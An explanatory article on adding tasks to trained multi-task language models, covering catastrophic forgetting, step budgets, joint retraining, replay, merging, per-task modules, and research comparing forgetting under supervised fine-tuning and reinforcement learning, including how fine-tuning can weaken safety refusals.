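# Adding tasks to a trained multi-task model: forgetting, step budgets and per-task modules

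## What it means to add a task to a trained model

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how models learn one thing after another. A recurring problem is how to add a task to a trained model that already performs several, while preserving its performance on the old ones. A task is a kind of problem with its own training data and its own measure of success, such as solving math problems, writing code or refusing dangerous requests. Many papers use "domain" or "capability" to mean much the same thing. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) defines a domain as a target capability that comes with a body of data curated to develop it.

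Developers usually add a task to a trained model for ordinary reasons. For example, a company releases a language model, a program that continues text and can therefore answer questions or write software. Some months later, a better collection of math problems appears, or customers want the model to use a search engine. Most developers can't afford to train a new model from scratch. Training the existing model a little more on the new material is cheap, but it can damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call forgetting.

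### Shared parameters and the weighted loss

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a multi-task model the tasks share parameters, so the same number may be used both to add fractions and to sort a list. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, separate the shared parameters from those that belong to a single task. Most multi-task networks of that time had a shared trunk, which turned the input into an internal representation, and a separate output section for each task. An ordinary language model has no task-specific sections. It does every task by predicting the next token (a word or part of one), and only the prompt distinguishes a math question from a request for a poem. All the tasks share all the parameters, so changing them to improve one task can alter the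 model's behavior on every other.

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. With K tasks, training looks for parameters θ that make a weighted sum of the task losses small:

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + w_K·L_K(θ)

L₁ is the average loss on the data of the first task, and w₁ sets how much that task counts. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels et al., 2025) describes two common ways that developers of language models choose these weights. One is to count every example equally. With 90,000 math examples and 10,000 safety examples, math then makes up about nine tenths of the sum. The other is to divide each task's total loss by its number of examples. The two tasks then count equally, but training may focus on a task that is easy for the model while a harder one lags.

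Sener and Koltun's more basic objection is that summing the task losses makes sense only if a single set of parameters works well for all the tasks. When tasks compete, one model may be better at math and another at code, and we can't rank the two from the data until somebody decides how much math performance is worth relative to code performance. Without that decision, we can only apply a weaker standard, Pareto optimality. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model does at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

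### Batches, steps and the step budget

Training updates the model's parameters using one batch of examples at a time. For each batch, the computer calculates the gradient (the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the loss fastest) and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Each such update is a step. Two tasks have a gradient conflict when the update that helps one points against the update that helps the other.

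Training on several tasks also requires choosing what goes into each batch. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) distinguish three procedures in *PiKE*. Random sampling fills each batch with examples from one randomly chosen task, while round-robin sampling takes the tasks in turn. Mixed sampling includes examples of all K tasks in every batch, with b_k examples from task k and b in total. The gradient is then the average over all b examples, so task k contributes in proportion to b_k/b, which plays the role of the weight w_k in the formula above.

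A developer can thus favor a task either by multiplying its loss or by sampling it more often. The two are equivalent on average, but weighting can waste computation. Corrado and colleagues point out that a task with a tiny weight still takes up its full place in the batch, and its examples require as much computation as any others although they barely change the model. Sampling such a task less often avoids the waste. *Multi-Task Contrastive Learning for 8192-Token Bilingual Text Embeddings* (2024), on a model that turns texts into vectors, draws one task for each pass through the network and uses only that task's loss instead of a sum.

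Training procedures often mask part of the text, leaving those tokens out of the loss, so a task's share of the sampled tokens can differ from its share of the tokens that count toward the loss. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) documents a mixture in which mathematics supplied half of the sampled tokens but only 43.58 percent of the tokens that counted toward the loss.

The step budget is the total number of steps allotted to a training run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the batch sizes and token counts for its training runs. For the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, each pretraining batch held 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 4,194,304 tokens. The run covered 5.93 trillion tokens, which makes about 1.4 million steps. A later stage on more specialized text covered 100 billion tokens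 in batches half as large, or about 48,000 steps. The computation in a step depends on the size of the batch and of the model, so two step counts are comparable only when both match.

### The stages at which a task can enter

Language models now go through several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on a huge and varied body of text. Mid-training continues this on a smaller mixture with a larger share of chosen material, such as math and code. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers, such as programs that pass their tests, more likely. Developers call everything after mid-training post-training. Some, including the Olmo team, add a stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in which the model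 learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

The term "mid-training" is recent and loosely defined. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a stage linking pretraining and post-training that strengthens selected abilities while preserving the model's foundational ones. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) offers a working definition that separates it from the older practice of continued pretraining. Mid-training keeps some general text in the mixture, whereas continued pretraining usually switches entirely to specialized text, making it the limiting case in which general text has zero weight.

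Liu and colleagues also treat training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and objective, and each starting from the parameters the previous phase produced. In this view, a developer can add a task either by appending a phase or by going back and changing the data of an earlier one. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) sorts continual learning methods by the stage at which they operate. A task does not have to pass through every stage. Morrison and colleagues took math and code through mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but trained tool use and safety by fine-tuning alone.

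### Five routes to a fifth task

Suppose the developers of a model that handles math, code, chat and safety want to add tool use, the ability to call outside programs. They have five main routes, which differ in what they require from the earlier training and in how much of the model they change.

Sequential training is the simplest method. The developers train the four-task model on tool-use data only. They need no old data or earlier copies of the model, so even someone who has downloaded a finished model without knowing what it was trained on can use this method. Every parameter can change, and the loss no longer contains any term for math, code, chat or safety. Some methods add a penalty for moving the parameters away from their old values, which is called regularization.

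Joint retraining mixes the tool-use data with the data of the four old tasks and trains the model again on all five. It changes every parameter, and the result replaces the finished four-task model. Developers may redo only post-training, or mid-training as well. Morrison and colleagues stress that redoing mid-training requires the original checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from the end of pretraining and all the mid-training data. Outsiders often have neither, because many open models are released with only their final parameters. Ettinger and colleagues published the data and intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3 so that others could intervene at any stage.

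With replay, the developers continue from the four-task model as in sequential training, but use part of the training for a stored sample of the old tasks' data. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) uses a memory of fixed size M, so each of T tasks has room for M/T examples, and that number shrinks with every new task. If the original answers are gone, the old model can generate answers to prompts from the old tasks. All parameters can still change, but the old tasks again influence the updates. If the share of old data is large enough, replay becomes close to joint retraining that starts from the finished model.

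Another approach is to train a separate copy of a common starting model on each task, then fuse these specialists into a single model of the original size. The developers must keep the specialists, and usually the starting model too. The fused model's parameters may differ from those of every specialist. One way to fuse the specialists is weight merging, which combines their parameters (also called weights) by arithmetic, such as averaging five copies number by number, without further training.

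The other way is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's behavior, typically by matching the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. A student trained only on the teacher's text is in an unfamiliar situation when it later has to continue its own. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) gives this mismatch as the reason for on-policy distillation, which *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines as having the student write the text itself and learn to match the teacher's token probabilities along the way. With several teachers, one per task, this method can combine their abilities in one student, but it requires more training, as well as prompts for every task. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) cites KAT-Coder-V2, whose developers combined five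 specialized coding models this way, as an example of the method in production.

In the last route, the developers freeze the four-task model and train only a per-task module, a set of new parameters for tool use that they attach to this frozen base. They need the finished model but no old data. The module may be an adapter (small layers inserted among the existing ones), a LoRA (a compact change to the model's weight matrices), a soft prompt (learned vectors that precede the input) or an expert (a block that runs in parallel with one of the model's own feed-forward blocks). With the module off, the model behaves exactly as before. But the total number of parameters grows with each added task, and either the user or a component called a router must choose the module for each input.

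Real systems combine these routes. Morrison and colleagues train a separate expert for each task, mixing general examples into its fine-tuning data as a kind of replay. They let some of the shared parameters change in the later stages, average the resulting versions of those parameters, and then train a router.

### Measuring the old tasks and the new one

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed the measures that most of this literature still uses. After each stage of training, they test the model on every task, including those it has not trained on yet, and record the scores in a grid. In the fictional grid below, a model first learns four tasks together, then tool use, then translation, each time without any of the earlier data. Scores run from 0 to 100.

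| After training on | Math | Code | Chat | Safety | Tool use | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first four tasks | 60 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 30 |
| tool use | 52 | 54 | 66 | 84 | 62 | 28 |
| translation | 54 | 40 | 64 | 78 | 56 | 71 |

The average score is the mean of the last row, 60.5, and the score on the newest task is 71. Backward transfer is the score on an old task after all training minus its score just after the model learned it, and papers usually report the mean over all the old tasks. Math went from 60 to 54, so its backward transfer is −6. The values for the other old tasks are −10 for code, −6 for chat, −12 for safety and −6 for tool use, which started from 62 in the second row. The mean is −8. Negative values indicate forgetting, but scores on old tasks can also rise. Code gained four points while the model was learning tool use, then lost them when the model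 learned translation.

Each of these numbers can mislead if it stands alone. Over the first five tasks, the average rose from 58 to 63.6 when the model learned tool use, although math, chat and safety all got worse, because one large gain outweighed three smaller losses. Backward transfer has the opposite weakness, since a model that learns nothing new has a backward transfer of exactly zero. The connection becomes clear with a further quantity, learning accuracy, which *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) uses for the mean of the scores that each task had just after the model learned it. Here that is the mean of 60, 50, 70, 90, 62 and 71, or about 67.2. For T tasks,

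average score = learning accuracy + ((T − 1)/T) × backward transfer

and in the example 67.2 − (5/6) × 8 gives 60.5. A method can therefore reach a good average by learning each task well and forgetting some of it, or by learning each task less well and keeping it.

Papers use different conventions. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reverses the sign of backward transfer, so that a lower number is better, and separately reports average forgetting, which is measured from the model's best score at any point on each task. For code that best score is 54, not 50, which raises the mean loss over the old tasks from 8 points to 8.8. Liu and colleagues measure forgetting as the rise in the loss on general web text, so a positive number indicates forgetting. Averages also depend on how the benchmarks are grouped. Morrison and colleagues test on 19 benchmarks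 but average over seven categories, so a single tool-use benchmark counts as much as five safety benchmarks together.

The definition of backward transfer doesn't quite fit joint retraining, because a model that learns all five tasks at once is never at a point where it has just learned the first four. The natural substitute for a score at that point is the old four-task model's score. If that model scored 60 on math and the retrained five-task model scores 57, adding the fifth task lowered the math score by three points, whatever the reason.

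## Why learning a new task damages the old ones

Psychologists studying memory first described forgetting in neural networks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that contain a one, until it answered all of them correctly, and then on the 17 that contain a two. After one pass through the second set, the network could no longer answer the first. In another experiment they copied a study in which people learned a list of paired items and then a second list that paired the same first items with new ones. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still recalled about half of the first list, while the network recalled almost none of it.

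The network learned both lists when it was trained on them together, so it had enough capacity for both, and the forgetting came from how the shared parameters changed. McCloskey and Cohen varied the number of hidden units and the learning rate, trained longer on the first list and froze some of the connections, but none of these changes solved the problem. A year later Roger Ratcliff reported the same effect in models of recognition memory, in both small and large networks, after a single presentation of new material.

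### What one step does to the old loss

A step on the new task moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg_new. Here g_new is the gradient of the new task's loss, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. For a small step, a Taylor expansion gives the effect on the loss of the old task:

L_old(θ − ηg_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − η(g_old · g_new) + ½η² g_newᵀH_old g_new

The second term contains the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the inner product is positive, this term lowers the old loss too. If it is negative, the tasks have a gradient conflict, and the term raises the old loss. The last term contains H_old, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. This term measures how sharply the old loss curves in the direction of the step, and it grows with the square of the learning rate.

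Training on the old task stops at or near a minimum, so g_old is close to zero. The first step on the new task can therefore harm the old one only through curvature. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for models that generate text. It measures how far a model's answers to old prompts have drifted and shows that this drift has zero slope at the starting point. But once the parameters leave the minimum, g_old is no longer zero and conflict can begin.

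A model with two weights shows both effects. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂), and its loss is half the squared error. The old task is a single example, the input (1, 1) with target 2, which the trained weights (1, 1) fit exactly. The new task is the input (1, 0) with target 0. Training on the new task alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, goes as follows.

| Steps on the new task | Weights | Old prediction | Old loss | g_old · g_new |
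|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.9, 1) | 1.9 | 0.005 | −0.090 |
| 2 | (0.81, 1) | 1.81 | 0.018 | −0.154 |
| 10 | (0.349, 1) | 1.349 | 0.212 | −0.227 |
| limit | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first step raises the old loss by 0.005, all of it from curvature. In the second step, the conflict adds 0.009 and the curvature about 0.004. Training ends at (0, 1), where the old prediction has fallen from 2 to 1. The weights (0, 2) solve both tasks, and training on the two examples together would reach them. Training on the new task alone can't, because the second entry of the new input is zero, so the second weight doesn't affect the new loss and no step changes it.

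If the new input is (1, −1) with a target of 0, the weights (1, 1) already predict it correctly, so nothing changes. If the target is 1, training raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount, ending at (1.5, 0.5), and the prediction for the old input is still 2. In a linear model the gradient on an example is the error times the input, so the inner product of two gradients has the inner product of the two inputs as a factor. That factor is 1 for (1, 1) and (1, 0), and 0 for (1, 1) and (1, −1). In deeper networks the internal representations of the inputs play a similar part, and researchers in the 1990s traced forgetting to overlap between them.

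### Task similarity and order

One might expect forgetting to grow steadily as tasks become less alike. In the two-weight model it doesn't. Let φ be the angle between the old and new inputs, and d the distance between the old solution and the weights that solve both tasks. After training on the new task, the error on the old one is

|x_old| · d · cos φ · sin φ

The error is zero when the inputs point the same way, because the new task then doesn't conflict with the old one. It is also zero when they are perpendicular. It is largest at 45 degrees, the angle in the example, where |x_old| and d are both √2 and the product is 1.

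Lee, Goldt and Saxe found a similar pattern in two-layer networks in 2021. They trained a student network to imitate one fixed teacher network and then another. Each teacher represented a task, so they could control how similar the tasks were. When the teachers relied on similar features, forgetting was greatest at intermediate similarity. The pattern became more complicated when the teachers also differed in how they combined features into an answer. In 2024, Goldfarb and colleagues showed for linear regression that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity when a model has many more parameters than its data require. When the model has barely enough parameters, forgetting falls as the tasks become more alike.

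Task order also affects forgetting. In the example, returning to the old task after the new one moves the weights from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), and another round of the new task moves them to (0, 1.5). The old prediction after each round of the new task is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the weights approach (0, 2). Evron and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that when linear regression tasks share a solution and repeat in a cycle, forgetting approaches zero. Their bound on forgetting grows with the square of the number of tasks, but a random order removes that factor. For tasks that each come only once, Li and Hiratani (2025) found it better to go from the least typical task to the most typical and to keep similar tasks apart.

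These results assume linear or very small models, and most also assume that one set of parameters can solve every task. Large language models have so many parameters that such a solution seems plausible for many pairs of tasks, but this is hard to check.

### Four stages of training for one agent

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked forgetting through a realistic sequence of post-training. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, first on competition math, then on answering questions with a search engine, then on customer service for an online shop using up to fifteen tools, and finally on following precise instructions. The math and instruction-following stages used only reinforcement learning. The two tool-using stages began with supervised fine-tuning because the base model didn't know the format for calling tools. The table gives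 the score on one benchmark per task after each stage.

| After training on | Math | Search | Shop service | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| math | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| shop service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Backward transfer is about −15.6 for math, −11.7 for search and −4.4 for shop service. Some transfer was positive: math training raised the search score from 13.3 to 22.0 before the model had seen any search data. Most of the damage came in the shop-service stage, which removed nearly all the gains from the math and search stages.

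To see where the model had changed, Wang and colleagues took texts written by the math-stage model and compared its next-token predictions at each position with those of every later checkpoint. On the competition problems, the math-stage model's predictions were fairly certain at 95 percent of positions, and later checkpoints agreed with more than 99 percent of these. At the remaining, uncertain positions, agreement fell to 73.8 percent after the supervised part of the search stage and to 67.2 percent after the supervised part of the shop stage. The reinforcement learning that followed in each stage left agreement unchanged, so supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the change. Agreement is only a rough guide to the score, since the first and larger drop came with a loss of only 2.5 points in math.

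Supervised fine-tuning also changed the parameters more than reinforcement learning did, typically three to seven times as much. If the direction and the curvature were the same, a change of that size would make the curvature term 9 to 49 times larger. The changes that reinforcement learning made for the four tasks were almost perpendicular to one another, with cosines no larger than 0.004. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks compete, but perpendicular changes neither help nor hurt each other at first order. The effect on the old tasks depends on how sensitive their outputs are to the new change, which a cosine between parameter changes doesn't measure.

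### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Several groups have directly compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model math, chemistry questions or tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. The reward depended only on whether an answer was right. They tested the models on six benchmarks of earlier abilities, including common sense, general knowledge and programming. Because settings such as the learning rate affect how much a model learns and forgets, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. With reinforcement learning, the earlier abilities barely changed as accuracy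 on the new task rose. With supervised fine-tuning they declined, most steeply when the new task was math, where even small gains in accuracy came with large losses in earlier abilities.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven question-answering tasks in a row. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's scores were on average 10.4 points below its best on each task, compared with 2.3 points after GRPO. On science questions, for example, the supervised model fell from 95.2 to 76.1, and the GRPO model from 95.6 to 93.0. A text-only model that learned grade-school math and then medical exam questions lost an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 1.8 with GRPO.

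The gap may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times higher, which makes the curvature term of each step a hundred times larger if the gradients are equal. GRPO also sometimes learned less. On questions about pathology images, the base model scored 21.8, the supervised model 62.2 and the GRPO model 41.3. Lowering the learning rate doesn't fix supervised fine-tuning, though. In *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), a supervised model trained at a lower rate forgot less but never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two.

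The difference can also be small. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming contests with a method that uses the model as its own teacher. The model writes a program, receives feedback such as an error message, and then recomputes the probabilities of the program's tokens with that feedback in its context. Training moves the original probabilities toward the new ones. They compared this on-policy self-distillation with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by the self-teacher.

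| Training method | Programming contests | Average of four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on self-teacher answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 48.8 | 42.4 |

Self-distillation learned the most and forgot the least, but all three methods lost only one or two points on the other tests. GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning on those tests only because of a creative-writing benchmark. Without that benchmark, the supervised model would be slightly ahead.

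### Why a model's own answers do less damage

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effects of those differences. The first, GRPO, learns from the model's own right and wrong answers. The second learned only from the model's own right answers, the third was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the fourth learned from right and wrong answers written by other models. The two methods that used the model's own answers caused little forgetting, and the two that used outside answers caused much more. Including wrong answers made no difference. Forgetting depended on whether the data was on-policy, meaning generated by the model itself as training goes on.

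Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In most of their runs, little changed when they removed the penalty that GRPO often includes for moving away from the original model. Lai and colleagues also found that this penalty wasn't what protected earlier tasks, though it is a common alternative explanation.

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose a model must say whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and any even digit counts as a right answer for a picture of a 4. The model gives 60 percent probability to "4", 5 percent to "0", 15 percent to the other even digits and 20 percent to odd ones. Training on its own right answers removes the odd digits and scales up the rest in proportion,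 which gives a KL divergence from the original model of −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Training on an outside label that is always "0" would move all the probability to an answer that had only 5 percent, which gives a KL divergence of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Both trained models are perfectly accurate, but the second has changed much more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only a model's own right answers gives the smallest KL divergence from the original of any perfectly accurate distribution.

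They then checked whether this drift predicts forgetting. In a small network that learned the even-or-odd task and had to remember how to classify pictures of clothing, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained only 34 to 58 percent. For language models, the KL divergence explained 71 percent. They also worked out the labels for the even-or-odd task that would give perfect accuracy with the least drift, and trained a network on those labels with ordinary supervision. That network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

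Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on answers it wrote once, before training began, caused clearly more forgetting than GRPO at similar gains. This is puzzling because, by the argument above, such data should be close to ideal. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data removed much of the damage. One likely reason is that a fixed set contains only a few answers per prompt, so repeated training pushes the model toward those particular texts and not toward the whole range of right answers it could have given. The model has also changed since it wrote them.

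Lai and colleagues suggest instead that supervised fine-tuning damages old tasks because it always pushes the model toward the reference answer, even when the question is far too hard for the model. GRPO compares the answers in a group with one another, so it makes no update when all of them are right or all are wrong. Their follow-up experiment fits this explanation poorly. When they removed the questions that the model never got right, which should have left only useful updates, forgetting under GRPO rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

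### When reinforcement learning forgets too

By 2026 other researchers were questioning how general the advantage was. Luo and colleagues point out that Lai and colleagues tested their model on datasets released two to seven years before the model, so its pretraining data may have included much of the material. Luo and colleagues built a benchmark from five image-and-text tasks, published in 2025, that the model did badly on before it was trained on them. The tasks included textbook medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning also caused severe forgetting on this benchmark.

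Luo and colleagues also have a theoretical objection to using drift on the new task as a predictor. They prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

B · √(H · D / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D the average KL divergence per token between the old model and the new one. But D has to be measured on the old task's prompts, and drift on the new task can stand in for it only if the tasks are similar. The bound is also loose. With a reward between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, a drift of only 0.0001 per token still allows a loss of 22 points.

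Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, found severe damage after reinforcement learning on just one new task. They trained image-and-text models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters for 600 steps on one of the recent tasks, then tested them on ten other benchmarks. In the worst case, a model that learned the medical questions almost perfectly lost 67 percent of its original score on another benchmark. The average over all ten benchmarks hardly changed, because other scores rose in the same runs. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose reporting the mean change over the k worst benchmarks, for every k from one to ten. Four text-only models forgot far less, so these results may not apply to ordinary language models.

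Whether the results are optimistic or pessimistic seems to depend on how new the task is to the model. Shenfeld and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both used small networks, with recognizing pictures of clothing as the old task and telling odd digits from even ones as the new task. Shenfeld's network had already seen some of the digit task in its initial training, and reinforcement learning preserved its knowledge of clothing well. Kumar's network had seen only clothing, and reinforcement learning cut its accuracy on clothing from 88.7 to 16.7 percent.

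A simulation by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They represented a model's behavior as a bell curve that had to move to cover a new target. When the model had only one curve, which already held old knowledge, it lost slightly more of that knowledge with the reinforcement learning objective than with the supervised one (0.70 against 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1). When a second curve was available for the new task, reinforcement learning moved that curve and left the first almost untouched, while supervised training still lost 0.12. On-policy training strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time, so it has little to strengthen if the model never answers the new task correctly.

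### Lost ability and hidden ability

A lower score on an old task doesn't always mean that the model has lost the ability. It may still be able to solve algebra problems but have learned to answer with a single letter, or to skip the reasoning that used to get it to the right answer. This matters in practice because changing the prompt can bring back a hidden ability, while a lost one requires more training.

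To tell whether a model has lost a skill or just isn't using it, researchers can change the prompt and leave the parameters alone. In 2024 Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning often changes a model's guess about which task a prompt calls for. Because fine-tuning data are mostly in English, they translated the test prompts into other languages, so that the prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data but required the same skill. This recovered part of the reasoning ability that models had seemed to lose when fine-tuned on code.

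Lai and colleagues tested their models with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one for a direct answer. After training with ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the score on a hard general-knowledge test fell from 47.5 to 35.4 with the reasoning prompt but rose from 40.0 to 41.0 with the direct one, so the model evidently still had much of the knowledge. After supervised fine-tuning, the score on the same test fell from 47.5 to 30.6 with the reasoning prompt and from 40.0 to 30.1 with the direct one. The drop with both prompts suggests that the model really lost some of the ability, though another prompt might have recovered it.

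In the sequence that Wang and colleagues studied, the model's search score rose from 14.6 to 33.5 during instruction training, which included no search data. Most of this recovery could be an ordinary benefit of instruction training, because the base model's search score rose from 13.3 to 26.4 when it received that training alone. The recovery is therefore weak evidence that the shop-service stage had only hidden the search ability. On questions that require several searches, the full sequence ended at 25.0 and instruction training alone at 25.3, so a hidden ability isn't needed to explain the result. In math, instruction training alone lowered the base model's score to zero, but the score in the full sequence recovered from 6.0 to 10.2, so some of the original math training had probably survived.

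### Safety training as an earlier task

Developers usually use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. If a developer or customer later fine-tunes the model on something else, refusing becomes an old task whose data are missing from the new training, and even harmless new data can weaken it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instruction-following examples and then tested them on harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from under 1 percent to about 16 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat, and from about 5 to about 32 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

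The amount of damage depends on the new task. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) reports that training Llama-2-7b-Chat to summarize conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to about 23 percent. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to about 15 percent, and training it on grade-school math raised it to only about 3 percent. The paper also reports that safety training had changed the model mainly in the first few tokens of its answers, so a fairly small change there can decide whether it refuses. When Qi and colleagues kept the probabilities of those tokens close to the original model's during fine-tuning, the rate stayed at about 3 percent or less for all three tasks, and the model still learned them. This agrees with the evidence that forgetting follows changes in outputs more closely than changes in parameters.

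Reinforcement learning may also cause less forgetting of refusals, but the evidence is indirect. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among the old tasks in their comparison. Their main result is an average over all the old tasks, so it doesn't show what happened to safety alone.

Some developers teach safety last so that their other training stages don't damage it. Wang and colleagues describe a final round of safety training as the last step before release. They also describe how Microsoft trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model in 2026, ending with a short stage of reinforcement learning on safety, unnecessary refusals and style. Microsoft kept some math, science and programming data in the mixture so that this stage wouldn't damage reasoning. Teaching safety last doesn't protect it from fine-tuning by customers after release. Lai and colleagues note that keeping a model close to its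 earlier behavior can also preserve biases and unsafe habits.

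## How joint retraining divides a fixed number of steps

Joint retraining avoids most of this damage because every old task keeps its own term in the loss. But all the tasks, old and new, share a fixed number of steps, so each gets fewer steps when another task is added.

### The arithmetic of one added task

Suppose a run has S steps and task i has a share p_i of them, with the shares adding up to 1. Task i then gets S·p_i steps. If every batch mixes all the tasks, task i still supplies as many examples as S·p_i whole batches would hold. When a new task takes a share q and the old tasks keep their proportions to one another, each old share shrinks from p_i to (1 − q)·p_i.

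With 100,000 steps and four equal tasks, each task gets 25,000. A fifth equal task takes a share q = 1/5 of the steps and leaves 20,000 for each old task. How much the loss on the old tasks rises depends on how quickly it falls with training. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss on a task after n steps is proportional to n to the power −0.3. Each old task's loss then rises by a factor of (20,000/25,000)^−0.3, or about 1.07. The table gives this and some alternatives.

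| Plan | Total steps | Steps per old task | Steps on each new task | Loss on each old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal tasks | 100,000 | 25,000 | – | 1.00 |
| Fifth task, equal share | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.07 |
| Fifth task, 5 percent share | 100,000 | 23,750 | 5,000 | 1.02 |
| Fifth task, equal share, longer run | 125,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.00 |
| Six new tasks, equal shares | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.32 |

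The developer must either accept a 7 percent higher loss on the old tasks or train for 125,000 steps. In general, keeping the old tasks' loss unchanged takes S/(1 − q) steps, where S is the original number of steps and q is the new task's share. Giving the new task a small share mostly shifts the extra loss to that task. If the new task follows the same curve, its loss after 5,000 steps is 1.62 times its loss after 25,000.

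The same curve also gives the best split of the budget when tasks differ in difficulty. The sum of the losses is lowest when each task's share of the steps is proportional to its difficulty raised to the power 1/1.3. A task whose loss is twice as high as another's after the same number of steps should therefore get about 1.7 times as many steps.

This assumes that the run starts from a checkpoint that has learned none of the tasks, such as the pretrained model. It also assumes that a step on one task doesn't help with the others, which is rarely true.

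### When steps on one task train another

Let t_ij be the value to task i of a step on task j, measured in steps on task i. The effective number of steps on task i is then

n_i = S · (p_i + the sum of t_ij·p_j over all other tasks j)

In the example, if a step on the fifth task is worth a quarter of a step to each old task, each old task gets 20,000 steps of its own plus the equivalent of 5,000 more, and its loss doesn't change. If each step on the fifth task instead undoes a quarter of a step on each old task, each is left with the equivalent of 15,000 steps, and its loss rises by 17 percent. An old task benefits from a new one only if a step on the new task helps it more than the average step in the old mixture did.

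For one small step, t_ij is the inner product of g_i and g_j divided by the squared length of g_i, so it is negative when the gradients conflict. Over a whole run the formula is only a rough guide, because the gradients change as the model learns.

An experiment in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) gives an idea of the size of t_ij. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model trained on math with reinforcement learning reached its best validation score after 525 steps, with a test score of 66.8. A copy first trained on code for 600 steps needed only 180 math steps to reach 66.5. The code training saved about 345 math steps, or a little over half a math step per code step. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Math training alone raised the code score from 29.6 to 34.7, while code training raised it to 52.7. The step counts are imprecise because the math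 validation set had only 30 problems.

### Steps, capacity and the direction of the update

Tasks in one model compete for steps, for capacity (the range of functions the model's parameters can represent) and for the direction of each update. Training longer makes up for a shortage of steps but not a shortage of capacity, which requires more parameters. When the tasks' gradients conflict, they cancel part of a step, and this can happen even in a large model with a large step budget.

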